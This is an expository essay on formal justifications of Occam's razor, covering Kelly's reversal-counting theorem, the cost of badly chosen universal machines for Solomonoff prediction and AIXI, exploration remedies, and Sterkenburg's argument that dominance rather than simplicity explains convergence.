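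The result doesn't support the weights in the universal prior. Kelly says that Occam's razor is not a good idea for inferring arbitrary computable functions. Suppose the question is which computable sequence we are observing. Whatever sequence a method settles on, others agree with it so far and depart from it later, so an opponent can force any number of reversals, whether the method starts with a sequence that has a ten-bit program or one that needs a million bits. Program length doesn't limit reversals the way the number of particles does.

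### Returning to a rejected answer

Kelly later developed an argument with Konstantin Genin that doesn't need levels of complexity. In the table, the guesser says "three", then "two", then "three" again. If there are three particles, the guesser had the right answer, dropped it for a wrong one, and then returned to it. Genin and Kelly call this a cycle in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness* (2015), and prove that every convergent method that avoids cycles obeys Occam's razor.

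By their definition, theory A is simpler than theory B if A implies that B is false, but no observation will ever refute B if A is true. "Exactly two particles" is simpler than "exactly three" because if there are only two, no observation can rule out a third. "Exactly three" isn't simpler than "exactly two", since observing the third particle would refute "exactly two".

Kelly, Genin and Lin (2016) spell out the short proof in *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability*. Suppose a method answers B when a simpler theory A also fits the data. If A is true, the method must eventually switch to A. At that point the data still haven't refuted B, so B could still be true, in which case the method must eventually return to it, producing the sequence B, A, B.

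Avoiding cycles is easier to defend than avoiding reversals in general, because it lets a method drop false answers. But it rules out fewer methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* shows with emeralds. Suppose they are either all green or green until some date and blue after it. A method could predict every day for a week that the change will come tomorrow, then settle on "all green". It gives up seven false answers but never returns to any of them, so it commits no cycle. Counting reversals rules this method out, because someone who says "all green" until a blue emerald turns up reverses at most once, while someone who starts by betting on a date may have to switch to "all green" and later to another date.

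Minimising reversals can also require patience. Suppose the machine emits two kinds of particle, and the investigator hears one rattling inside but can't tell which kind it is. Naming a kind now risks a reversal that waiting would avoid. Kelly, Genin and Lin prove that a method must wait whenever several simplest answers fit the data if it is to minimise reversals.

The philosopher Elliott Sober doubted that any of this would carry over to statistics, where data rarely refute a theory outright. For example, a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. But small effects become detectable one by one as a sample grows. In Kelly's example, a quantity has two components whose true averages are 0.05 and 0.005. A standard statistical score, the Bayesian information criterion, favours the answer that both are zero at about 200 observations and the answer that only one is zero at about 30,000.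 Detecting that neither is zero takes millions of observations.

In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) worked out which hypotheses random samples can verify and used this to restate the razor in terms of chance. A method obeys the statistical version if its probability of giving an answer more complex than the truth never exceeds a chosen limit, such as 5%. They proved that any method that keeps cycles in its chances of giving each answer below that limit must obey this version of the razor.

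Genin's *Dissertation Abstract* describes a related goal, that a method's chance of finding the truth should never fall by more than a small amount as the sample grows. In his example of a statistical method that fails to meet this goal, a trial with 100 patients has a better than even chance of detecting that a drug works, while a replication with 150 has only a 40% chance. He proves that for typical problems some methods keep such drops below any chosen limit, and that all of these methods must obey a probabilistic version of Occam's razor.

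### How much depends on the worst case

Suppose an investigator has seen two particles, knows that there is at most one more and gives "three" a probability of 90%. If there is a third particle, it has a 10% chance of arriving each day until it arrives. An investigator who always names the more probable answer says "three" until 21 days have passed without a particle, then switches to "two". If the third particle arrives after that, the investigator makes two reversals, one more than the counting method. But by the investigator's own probabilities, there is an 80% chance that it arrives before the switch. The expected number of reversals is about 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the counting method.

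Kelly acknowledges this limit. He shows that following the razor has a lower expected number of reversals than every rival of this kind only if the probability that no more effects will appear is at least one half. Assuming this would mean assuming the bias towards simplicity that he wanted to avoid, so he relies on the worst case instead.

In a forum discussion of *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a critic complained that the rules and the hostile opponent seem designed to make the razor win, and that they have little bearing on more typical situations. A defender answered that Kelly was looking for a sense in which the razor works without a prior that favours simplicity, and that worst-case efficiency is one. The theorem achieves that, but it gives someone with good evidence that more effects are coming little reason to follow the razor.

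Cosma Shalizi, who mentions that Kelly is a friend, is more sympathetic in his notebook page *Occam's Razor*. He considers Kelly's work one of very few attempts to justify the razor that neither assume the conclusion nor answer a different question. He does not find the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" very compelling, but he expects that better ones are possible. He also thinks experience contradicts the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true, so for him the razor can only be a guide to inquiry.

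### A rule for searching

Kelly's proof does not assign probabilities to theories. An investigator who has seen two particles answers "two" because that is the safest starting point if more appear, and answering "two" would be equally good advice if there were fifty. The theorem therefore supports a way of searching, without implying that the world is simple or that the current answer is probably true.

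Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, argues that science needs more than this. Accepted aerodynamics fits all past flights, but so does a variant in which aircraft start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If only simplicity favours the accepted theory, a justification of simplicity should explain why passengers can board with confidence. Kelly argues that choosing the variant risks an extra reversal, but that risk is no reason to expect a safe flight.

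Kelly holds that scientists should believe the theories they choose, because someone who never commits to an answer never converges. Fitzpatrick replies that this is still a reason about the long run. Kelly could also answer that nobody has solved the problem of induction, and that efficient searching is the most we can hope to justify. Fitzpatrick agrees that nobody has solved it, but denies that an account can solve the puzzle about simplicity if it gives no support to predictions about tomorrow.

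The convergence theorem for mixtures gives the passengers no reason for confidence either. A mixture with most of its weight on the variant would also converge, after one very bad prediction. Confidence about tomorrow's flight requires a prior that already favours the accepted theory, and Kelly objected to the Bayesian defence on the grounds that such a prior assumes what it is supposed to justify. Fitzpatrick mentions a way out proposed by Sober, which is to deny that simplicity itself justifies favouring a theory. Sober argues that in many cases where scientists appeal to simplicity, their real grounds are background knowledge about the particular subject.

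## 2003–2015: What a badly chosen universal machine costs

Sober's answer doesn't help a defender of the universal prior, because it relies on background knowledge about a particular subject, and the universal prior is meant to work for every subject. The universal prior favours hypotheses with short programs, and which programs are short depends on the machine. A bad choice of machine does only limited damage to a predictor, although the limit may exceed all the data anyone will ever have. The damage can be permanent for an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

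### A 1,000-bit translation program

The standard reply to this objection is the invariance theorem, by which program lengths on two machines differ by at most the length of a translation program. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine raises this limit by at most a constant.

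Suppose machine B needs a 1,000-bit program to imitate machine A. B's prior then assigns every sequence at least 2^(−1000) times the probability that A's prior does, so B's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than A's on a sequence of any length. Over a billion observations, the extra loss averages at most a millionth of a bit per observation.

But in a medical study with 300 patients, each of whom either recovers or doesn't, a limit of 1,000 extra bits guarantees nothing, because someone who gives even odds every time loses only 300 bits. The predictor may in fact do little better than even odds. Suppose B copies the rest of its input to its output if the first bit is 0, and runs A's programs only after reading one particular string of 1,000 bits that starts with 1. On any other input it prints nothing. B is universal because it can run everything that A can. After 299 patients, the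 copying program contributes 2^(−300) to the probability of the results so far, and all of A's programs together contribute at most 2^(−1000). Even if all 299 recovered, B's probability that the last patient will recover is within 10^(−200) of one half.

A thousand bits is only about 125 typed characters, and most interpreters for real programming languages are far longer. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the data, the theory doesn't guarantee any correct predictions.

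Leike and Hutter argue that excluding contrived machines like B by requiring short translation programs to and from some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing by letting universal machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looking for a stable distribution over machines. He found that none exists. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter considers identifying natural universal machines the most important and probably the hardest open problem in the field.

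### What the machine changes in the limit

If the true probabilities are computable, the predictors of all universal machines converge to them with probability 1, and therefore to each other. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, added that the total error rarely far exceeds the bound on its expected value. With error measured by the square roots of the probabilities, as in Rathmanner and Hutter's result, that bound is ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. The chance that the total exceeds it by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For a hypothesis with weight 2^(−50) on machine A and 2^(−1050) on machine B, the bounds are about 35 and 728. On either machine, the chance of exceeding the bound by 20 or more is less than 1 in 20,000.

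In 2003 Hutter left open whether the exceptions to convergence include any sequences that are random in Per Martin-Löf's sense. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin if it passes every randomness test that a program can apply, such as the test that half its bits are 1s in the long run. Equivalently, the universal prior never gives an opening of the sequence more than some fixed constant times the probability the coin gives it. Tossing a fair coin forever produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1, so one might expect a universal predictor's probability for the next bit to approach one half on every such sequence.

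Hutter and Muchnik found a universal predictor that fails on a random sequence, α, which they built from a universal prior M. At step n, the next bit of α is 0 if M would then give the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M's probability for the first n bits therefore never exceeds the probability a fair coin gives them, so α is random. No program can compute α, but a program can approximate it by using lower bounds on M in place of M. Read as binary numbers between 0 and 1, the successive approximations only rise towards α.

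The predictor that fails gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that the data are the digits of a random number below α. Because the approximations to α only rise, a program can approximate this hypothesis from below, so it belongs to Levin's class. Suppose α begins 101. The hypothesis gives probability 1/8 to each of 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, less than 1/8 to 101, and nothing to 110 or 111. After the first 1, it gives all the remaining probability to 0, because any number that starts with 11 is above α. The same happens at every 0 in α. The hypothesis gives every 1 in α less than an even chance, so it loses on the 1s what it gained on the 0s, and the data never decisively favor either it or the fair-coin hypothesis.

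Hutter and Muchnik gave this hypothesis a weight of 8/9 and M a weight of 1/9. The resulting mixture is still universal because it contains M. Whenever the next two bits of α are 01, the mixture assigns the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, although its probability under the coin is 1/2. This happens at about a quarter of the positions in a random sequence, so the errors never stop.

We can average this predictor half and half with a fair coin to make a second one whose predictions differ from the first's forever on α. The first predictor never gives an opening of α more probability than the coin does, so the coin keeps at least half the weight in the average. Wherever the first predictor gives a 0 a probability of 2/3 or more, the second gives it a probability at least 1/12 lower. Both predictors are universal, and both converge to one half with probability 1 if the coin is fair. Their predictions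 can still differ forever on α because a fair coin produces that sequence with probability zero.

If only some universal priors failed in this way, that would be a reason to prefer the others. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, proved that every mixture over Levin's class, whatever its weights, fails on some random sequence. They left open whether the same holds for universal priors that are not mixtures. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended Hutter and Muchnik's result from the fair coin to every computable measure that keeps the probability of each bit at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

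The trouble comes from hypotheses like "a random number below α", which a program can approximate but not compute. Hutter and Muchnik proved that a mixture over the computable measures alone converges on every random sequence, but no program can approximate that mixture. They also found a predictor that converges on all these sequences and that a program can approximate from below, but it doesn't dominate Levin's class. For someone with a finite amount of data, the 1,000 bits matter much more than any of this.

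### AIXI, an agent that plans with a universal prior

In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from predictors, whose predictions don't affect what they observe, to agents whose actions do. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is an environment, which assigns probabilities to observations and rewards based on the actions so far. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Later rewards count for less, so that the total value of an endless stream of rewards is finite.

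Hutter's agent, AIXI, starts with a universal prior, which gives each environment a weight. Before each action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and calculates every policy's expected future reward under the new weights. It then takes the action given by the policy with the highest expected reward. No program can carry out this calculation exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

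Part of the convergence theorem also holds for AIXI. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of the reward from that policy converges to the true value. But it may never learn what rewards other actions would have brought. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and the left one always gives a reward of 0.02 while the right one always gives 1. An agent that only pulls the left lever will soon predict that lever's reward correctly, but after a million pulls it may still be wrong about the reward from the right lever.

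Leike and Hutter describe a universal prior that makes an agent with a limited lifetime consider all policies equally good, even the worst. If the agent lives for 1,000 steps and has two possible actions at each, every program on their machine begins with 1,000 arbitrary bits. Wherever one of these bits is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. Because the bits are as random as coin tosses, the agent expects the same results from every action. This resembles the example of the 300 patients. An agent that lived much longer on the same machine would no longer be indifferent.

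### The dogmatic prior

Extra time doesn't help with Leike and Hutter's other example, the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", we can define a punishing environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment gives observations and rewards with the same probabilities as an ordinary universal mixture. After the agent first deviates, every reward is 0. The dogmatic prior gives a weight of 1/2 to the punishing environment and 1/200 to the ordinary mixture. It is still universal because every environment in the class has positive weight.

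While the agent pulls the left lever, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds between them at 100 to 1, however many times the agent pulls. The agent expects a reward of at most 1/101 per step from switching to the right lever, because that is the probability it gives to escaping punishment. Once it has learned that the left lever pays 0.02, it prefers to stay, so it never pulls the right lever, even though a single pull would refute the punishing environment.

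Leike and Hutter prove that a dogmatic prior exists for every computable policy and every positive threshold. An agent with this prior follows the policy as long as expected future reward under the ordinary mixture stays above the threshold. For example, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 1/100 can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

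A change of prior on this scale would hardly matter for a predictor. If the new mixture gives the old one a weight of 1/200, the extra loss is less than eight bits over an infinite sequence. The agent at the levers, by contrast, gives up 98% of the available reward at every step.

Positive weight on the true environment thus ensures learning only if the data arrive whatever the learner does. The dogmatic agent gives the true environment positive weight, and its predictions about the left lever converge. But it can never distinguish the true environment from the punishing one, because they differ only in what happens after an action it never takes. The initial weights therefore matter permanently, and a preference for short programs protects the agent only if the machine is a good one. The dogmatic prior is itself a simplicity prior, since its machine can select the punishing environment with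 a single bit.

The dogmatic machine nearly passes the test of short translation programs, although defenders of AIXI can reply that nobody would build it, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. With a threshold of 1/100, running the original machine on the dogmatic one takes at most seven bits. The program for the other direction has to describe the original machine, the policy and the threshold, but a policy such as "always pull the left lever" has a short description. Even a natural machine would not remove the problem entirely. Laurent Orseau had shown by 2010 that AIXI doesn't learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Because early rewards count for more, the agent has to start collecting them before it knows much, and it stops exploring when, given its prior, it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain.

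### What remains of AIXI's optimality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different universal prior. They also proved that for some universal priors, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

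Hutter had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. A policy P is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose policy Q does better than P in some environment. The two must then take different actions at some point in a shared history. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes P's action and 0 forever otherwise. P does better than Q there, so Q does not do at least as well as P in every environment.

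Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to the choice of universal machine. In some narrower classes of environments, a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally whatever its prior. The main example is Markov decision processes (environments whose next state depends only on the present state and action) in which the agent can always get back to any state, provided that it plans further and further ahead as time passes.

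### Making the agent explore

The usual remedy is to make the agent try actions that it calculates to be worse. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random using its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. With the dogmatic prior, about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture, which includes environments where the best policy is to pull the right lever. The agent eventually pulls it, receives 1 and rules out the punishing environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the value of this strategy converges to the optimal value. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, the agent's total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of steps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad universal priors.

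A simpler method is for the agent to act at random on a fixed share of steps. If it chooses a lever at random on 1% of steps, it first pulls the right lever after about 200 steps on average. Once it prefers the right lever, it still pulls the left one on 0.5% of steps, so it loses an average reward of 0.0049 per step forever.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) analyses this kind of exploration in Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the value of its own actions and takes the one with the highest predicted value. The agent's performance eventually comes within a distance of the optimum that depends on how often it explores. Elliot Catt and colleagues, who introduced Self-AIXI in 2023, tried to prove that it becomes optimal without forced exploration, but the 2026 paper finds their assumptions unjustified.

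Exploration is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose the right lever really does end all future rewards. An agent that pulls it gets 0 forever, whatever it does next, so a guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible from its current position still holds. Leike and Hutter raise this objection to such guarantees when they discuss BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013. On any universal machine, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

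Before anyone pulls the right lever, a correct warning and a dogmatic one fit the evidence equally well. An agent may never learn if it always heeds such warnings, but it may destroy itself if it always tests them. The bound on Thompson sampling's total shortfall avoids this dilemma by assuming that the agent can recover. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality for general agents would be without that assumption.

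## 2016–2026: The argument that dominance, not simplicity, does the work

A predictor doesn't have the agent's problem, because its predictions don't affect what it observes. However small the initial weight of the true hypothesis, the data will eventually make up for it. In 2016 the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg used this fact to argue that the best-known attempt to prove Occam's razor depends on an assumption about computability and has little to do with simplicity. Defenders can answer that every prior over infinitely many hypotheses has to favour simplicity in some way, and that weights based on program length are provably the best available.

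### An argument for Occam's razor

In their textbook, Li and Vitányi describe a widespread belief that the better a theory compresses the data, the better it predicts. They claim to show that "compression is almost always the best strategy" for predictors like Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg turns this into an argument with two premises. The first is that Solomonoff's predictors, and no others, have a preference for simplicity. The second is that these predictors converge to the truth in essentially every case. If both are true, a preference for simplicity is enough to make a predictor converge.

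The words "and no others" are necessary. A mixture with a weight of 2/3 on "all 1s" and 1/3 on "alternating" prefers the simpler of its two hypotheses, but it fails on nearly every other sequence. The argument works only if a preference for simplicity means the one in Solomonoff's definition, in which a universal machine runs a random program and sequences with shorter programs are more probable.

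"Essentially every case" also leaves out a condition of Solomonoff's 1978 theorem, which requires the source of the data to be effective, Sterkenburg's word for lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg accepts both premises but objects that, once this condition is stated in full, they describe nearly the same property.

### The same predictors as mixtures

The objection relies on a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. People had long known that the prior of a universal machine agrees with a weighted average over Levin's list up to a constant factor. The theorem removes that factor by showing that the priors of universal machines are exactly the weighted averages over the list with lower semicomputable weights.

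Half of this follows from how a universal machine works, because each hypothesis's weight is the probability that the coin tosses begin with a code for it.

The other half is to turn given weights into codes. Suppose "all 1s" and "alternating" each have weight 3/8, and the fair coin has weight 1/4. No single code has probability 3/8, but two codes can add up to it. We can give "all 1s" the codes 00 and 100, "alternating" the codes 01 and 101, and the coin the code 11. None of these is the beginning of another, and the probabilities are 1/4 + 1/8, 1/4 + 1/8 and 1/4. A weight such as 1/3 needs infinitely many codes (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on), which is also possible.

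Wood, Sunehag and Hutter considered their theorem a minor improvement on what people already knew. Sterkenburg thinks it matters a lot, because it lets him restate the argument for Occam's razor without mentioning programs. In the new version, Solomonoff's predictors are the mixtures that give positive weight to every effective source and to nothing else, so they assume that the source is effective. Any mixture converges if its assumption is true, and the bound on its total expected loss is minus the logarithm of the true hypothesis's weight, as in Solomonoff's theorem. The conclusion is then that predictors that assume an effective source converge if the source is effective, which nobody would take as evidence for Occam's razor.

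He compares the result with a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. De Finetti proved that the predictors that ignore the order of the observations, as Carnap's early system did, are exactly the mixtures over coins with different biases. Ignoring the order therefore commits a predictor to treating the data as tosses of a coin, even though it looks like a neutral starting point. This is why Laplace's rule never learns the sequence 101010.... Similarly, running random programs on a universal machine commits the predictor to treating the data as the output of an effective source, though it also looks neutral.

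Sterkenburg concluded that this assumption, not simplicity, is the characteristic element of Solomonoff's theory. This substantial assumption makes the class of hypotheses small enough for each to have a positive weight and large enough to contain every computable one. He restricts his conclusion to Solomonoff's approach and makes no claim about the minimum description length principle, a practical statistical method that Solomonoff's work inspired. That method measures the complexity of whole classes of hypotheses.

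### Biased coins and late output

A defender could object that program lengths are still there in the original definition, whatever else one can write in its place. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, showed that even this depends on an arbitrary choice. The usual definition feeds the machine fair coin tosses, which make short inputs more probable than long ones and give inputs of equal length the same probability. He proved that almost any other random input leads to the same class of priors. The input only has to come from a computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. (He also excludes machines that have a code with probability zero under that measure.)

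Suppose the coin lands 1 nine times out of ten. An input of ten 1s then has a probability of about 35%, while an input of four 0s has a probability of one in ten thousand. Yet a machine can recover fair tosses from this coin by reading the tosses in pairs. It treats 10 as a 1 and 01 as a 0, and throws away 11 and 00. If it then runs Solomonoff's original machine on the recovered tosses, its output has the same probabilities as with a fair coin. The full proof adds a step to ensure that the new machine can still imitate every other machine.

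This allows a parody of the argument for Occam's razor. Predictors built with the biased coin favour sequences whose programs consist mostly of 1s. These predictors converge in essentially every case. Therefore we should favour sequences whose programs consist mostly of 1s. Both arguments use the same class of predictors and the same theorem, so it is hard to see why one conclusion should follow but not the other.

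Even with a fair coin, the same prior can come from a machine on which nothing has a short program. Sterkenburg proved that for every universal prior there is a machine that produces it but isn't universal. One can build such a machine by modifying a universal one so that it reads and ignores one extra bit of input before printing each bit. A 50-bit program for endless 1s then needs 1,050 bits of input before the thousandth 1 appears. But the 1,000 extra bits can take any values, so 2^1000 different inputs work, each with probability 2^(−1050). Their total probability is 2^(−50), the same as before. All the predictions are therefore unchanged, even though no sequence has a program shorter than itself on the new machine.

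The best reply to these constructions is that describing a predictor differently doesn't change what it does. On an ordinary universal machine, the sequences that Solomonoff's prior favours have short programs, even if one can also generate the prior from biased coins. Dominance guarantees this. If a short program prints an infinite sequence, the hypothesis that this sequence will occur is in Levin's class. Every prior that dominates the class must therefore give each initial segment of the sequence a probability above some fixed level. Up to a constant factor, that level is higher for shorter programs.

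Sterkenburg answers this in his 2026 chapter. He still cites the representation theorem, but now as a sign of a more basic problem, that nobody has shown what the preference for simplicity contributes. The predictors are valuable because they converge for every computable source. This convergence is proved from dominance, a property that doesn't depend on how we describe the predictor. Dominance is therefore the theory's answer to what makes for good prediction, and Sterkenburg writes that "it is not clear what Occam's razor adds to this answer."

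Putnam's proof supports him because it applies even to a computable predictor that weights its hypotheses strictly by length. A predictor that dominates all the computable hypotheses converges whether or not its designer considered length.

### Two priors over hypotheses

When a predictor is a weighted average of hypotheses, different weights can produce the same predictions, because some hypotheses are themselves averages of others. Suppose the hypotheses are "all 1s", "alternating" and "either", in which a fair coin toss decides which of the first two patterns the whole sequence follows. Weights of 1/3 on each produce the same predictions as weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

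Leon Lang uses a simpler version of this example when he discusses *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, his essay comparing two priors over Levin's class. The first prior gives a hypothesis the probability that random input to a universal machine starts with a code for it. The probabilities of different codes for the same hypothesis add up, so a hypothesis with very many long codes can get a large weight without having a short one. The second prior gives the hypothesis in position i on a list the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints i. Averaging over the hypotheses with either prior gives the same probabilities for sequences, up to a constant factor.

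The priors themselves can be very different. Lang reports an argument by Cole Wyeth that the first one changes drastically with the machine. Suppose a second universal machine runs a code only if the input contains it twice in a row. A hypothesis whose weight comes from one 20-bit code falls from 2^(−20) to 2^(−40), and one whose weight comes from a 1,000-bit code falls from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−2000), so no constant factor covers all such changes. The probabilities of sequences still agree up to a constant factor, because the second machine can simulate the first. If the code that makes it do so has 100 bits, repeating that code takes 200 bits, and every code after that needs to appear only once. The second machine therefore gives every sequence at least 2^(−200) times the probability that the first one does.

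Lang finds the prior based on K more useful for mathematics, because a program can approximate its weights from below and changing the machine changes them by at most a constant factor. But he also calls it "ultimately arbitrary". His proof that it leads back to Solomonoff's distribution requires only that a program can approximate the weights from below and that every item on the list gets some weight, so very different weights with these two properties would also work.

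Lang nevertheless thinks that the theory justifies Occam's razor. He argues that if we assume only that a random program generated our world, hypotheses with short codes automatically get more weight. This gives someone who accepts the assumption a reason to believe in simplicity, though it depends on the fair coin and the choice of machine. The convergence theorem doesn't need this assumption. Lang points out that the predictor would converge even if an adversary had chosen the program to make prediction hard.

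A reader of the essay asked why the weights matter if the predictions are the same. Lang first replied that if a prior puts all its weight on "either", its weights can never change, whereas they can if it divides its weight between "all 1s" and "alternating". The reader pointed out that the same revision happens inside "either". After the data begin 11, it predicts 1s with certainty, just as the divided prior does. Lang withdrew the claim that the difference was practical, but maintained that the weights affect which error bound one can prove, and that they matter for some relatives of AIXI that use the updated weights directly.

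### Weights have to shrink

Defenders of simplicity also argue from the fact that the weights in any prior over an infinite list of hypotheses must shrink toward zero. A participant in the forum discussion *Against Occam's Razor* points out that if the list is in order of complexity, very complex hypotheses must be very improbable. This holds for any measure of complexity that lets us list the hypotheses in order. A weak form of Occam's razor is unavoidable because hypotheses can be arbitrarily complex but not arbitrarily simple.

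The forum post *Simplicity Priors are Tautological* argues that every non-uniform prior favours simplicity by definition, because it measures a hypothesis's complexity by minus the logarithm of its probability, which is the hypothesis's length in a code designed for the prior. A commenter replies that this is why the definition of Kolmogorov complexity fixes a universal language in advance, since calling a hypothesis simple would otherwise mean nothing.

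The tautology is more useful to the critics. If every prior favours simplicity, simplicity can't explain why some priors do better than others. Sterkenburg applies the same reasoning to predictors. Since every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, the advice to favour simplicity doesn't exclude any of them.

Once we fix a language, the argument about shrinking weights applies only to the far end of the list. Suppose we list hypotheses by program length and give the one in position i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. If we then reverse the weights of the first billion hypotheses, the billionth gets 1/2 and the first gets the weight the billionth had.

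| Position on the list | Regret bound before the reversal (bits) | Regret bound after the reversal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 59.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 59.8 |
| 1 billion | 59.8 | 1 |
| 2 billion | 61.8 | 61.8 |

The reversed prior still meets the condition that defenders call unavoidable, since the hypotheses after the first billion have a total weight of only about one in a billion. But among the first billion, it always gives more weight to the hypothesis further down the list. Another participant in *Against Occam's Razor* objects that people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and a prior can be arbitrarily anti-Occam over all of those. The weights have to shrink eventually, but possibly only among hypotheses that no one will ever consider.

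A defender can point out that we can't reverse the whole ranking, because an infinite list has no last hypothesis to put first, while ranking hypotheses from the simplest up is easy. The reversal in this example also adds less than 60 bits to the bound for "all 1s". But the bound can rise much further if we reverse more of the list. If we reverse the first 2^10,000 hypotheses, it could be as high as 20,000 bits, and the condition on the far end would still hold.

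### Are weights of 2^(−K) the best?

The shrinking argument leaves out an advantage of the prior based on K. Compared with any other weights that a program can approximate from below, the weights 2^(−K) are never smaller by more than a constant factor, and for some hypotheses they may be larger by an arbitrarily large factor. Lang, who credits Wyeth with explaining this to him, derives it from the coding theorem, a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity.

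The idea is to turn the rival's weights into a code. Let W(i) be the rival's weight for the hypothesis in position i. A program produces rising lower bounds on all these weights. Whenever the lower bound on W(i) passes one or more new powers of 1/2, i is assigned a codeword whose probability is half the largest of those powers. Suppose W(7) is 0.3 and its lower bounds begin 0.05, 0.13, 0.26. The largest new powers they pass are 1/32, 1/8 and 1/4, so position 7 receives codewords with probabilities 1/64, 1/16 and 1/8.

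These add up to about 0.2, which is less than 0.3. In general, the probabilities of the codewords for i add up to at most W(i), because each is at least double the one before and the last is at most half of W(i). The total over all codewords is therefore at most 1. By a version of Kraft's inequality, one can then assign prefix-free codewords of the required lengths in whatever order the requests arrive.

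The shortest codeword for i is at most 2 bits longer than −log₂ W(i). A program can decode it by repeating the whole process until it hands out that codeword, then printing i. If the instructions for this take c bits on the universal machine, then

K(i) ≤ −log₂ W(i) + 2 + c,

so 2^(−K(i)) is at least 2^(−(c + 2)) times W(i). For a rival whose instructions take 200 bits, the weights based on K are at worst 2^202 times smaller, and the regret bound for every hypothesis is at most 202 bits higher. In the other direction there is no limit, as the earlier comparison of 2^(−1,000,000) with about 2^(−30) for the millionth hypothesis on Levin's list illustrates.

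No weights that a program can calculate exactly have this property. Given such weights, another program could search the list for a hypothesis with a weight below 1/4, then for a new one below 1/16, then below 1/64, and so on, and give these hypotheses the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The new weights are more than 2, 4 and 8 times the old ones, and the factors keep growing.

The weights based on K also change by at most a constant factor when the list is reordered, provided that a program can do the reordering. Suppose a computable rule f moves the hypothesis in position i to position f(i) and fills every position exactly once. Adding instructions for f to the shortest program for i gives a program that prints f(i), so K(f(i)) is at most K(i) plus the length of those instructions. To go back from a position j, a program can try i = 1, 2, 3 and so on until f(i) = j, which must happen because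 f fills every position. K(i) and K(f(i)) therefore differ by at most a constant, which bounds the change in each weight by a constant factor.

Such a reordering can look drastic. For example, f might keep the first binary digit of each position and encrypt the rest, 128 at a time, with a fixed key, so that positions with an obvious pattern look random. But K would change by no more than the length of the encryption program and the key, even for positions with a million digits. Sterkenburg cites a 1958 theorem by Hartley Rogers that any two lists based on standard numberings of all the machines differ only by a computable reordering. The advantage of 2^(−K) therefore doesn't depend on which of these lists we start with.

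### Dominance among weights

This is the strongest mathematical case for program length, and Hutter has used it to argue that a mixture with the weights 2^(−K) is the best of all universal mixtures. But the derivation has the same structure as the proof of convergence. A program can approximate the weights 2^(−K) from below by running all programs in parallel and raising a weight whenever it finds a shorter program for that position. The weights therefore belong to the class of weights that can be approximated from below, and they are optimal because they dominate every other member of that class.

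Other weights that dominate the class would be equally good. One can list all the weight functions that a program can approximate from below and take their weighted average, with coefficients 1/2, 1/4, and so on. This average dominates them all, and its construction doesn't use the length of a program for i. But the average can itself be approximated from below, so the weights 2^(−K) dominate it too, and the two agree up to a constant factor.

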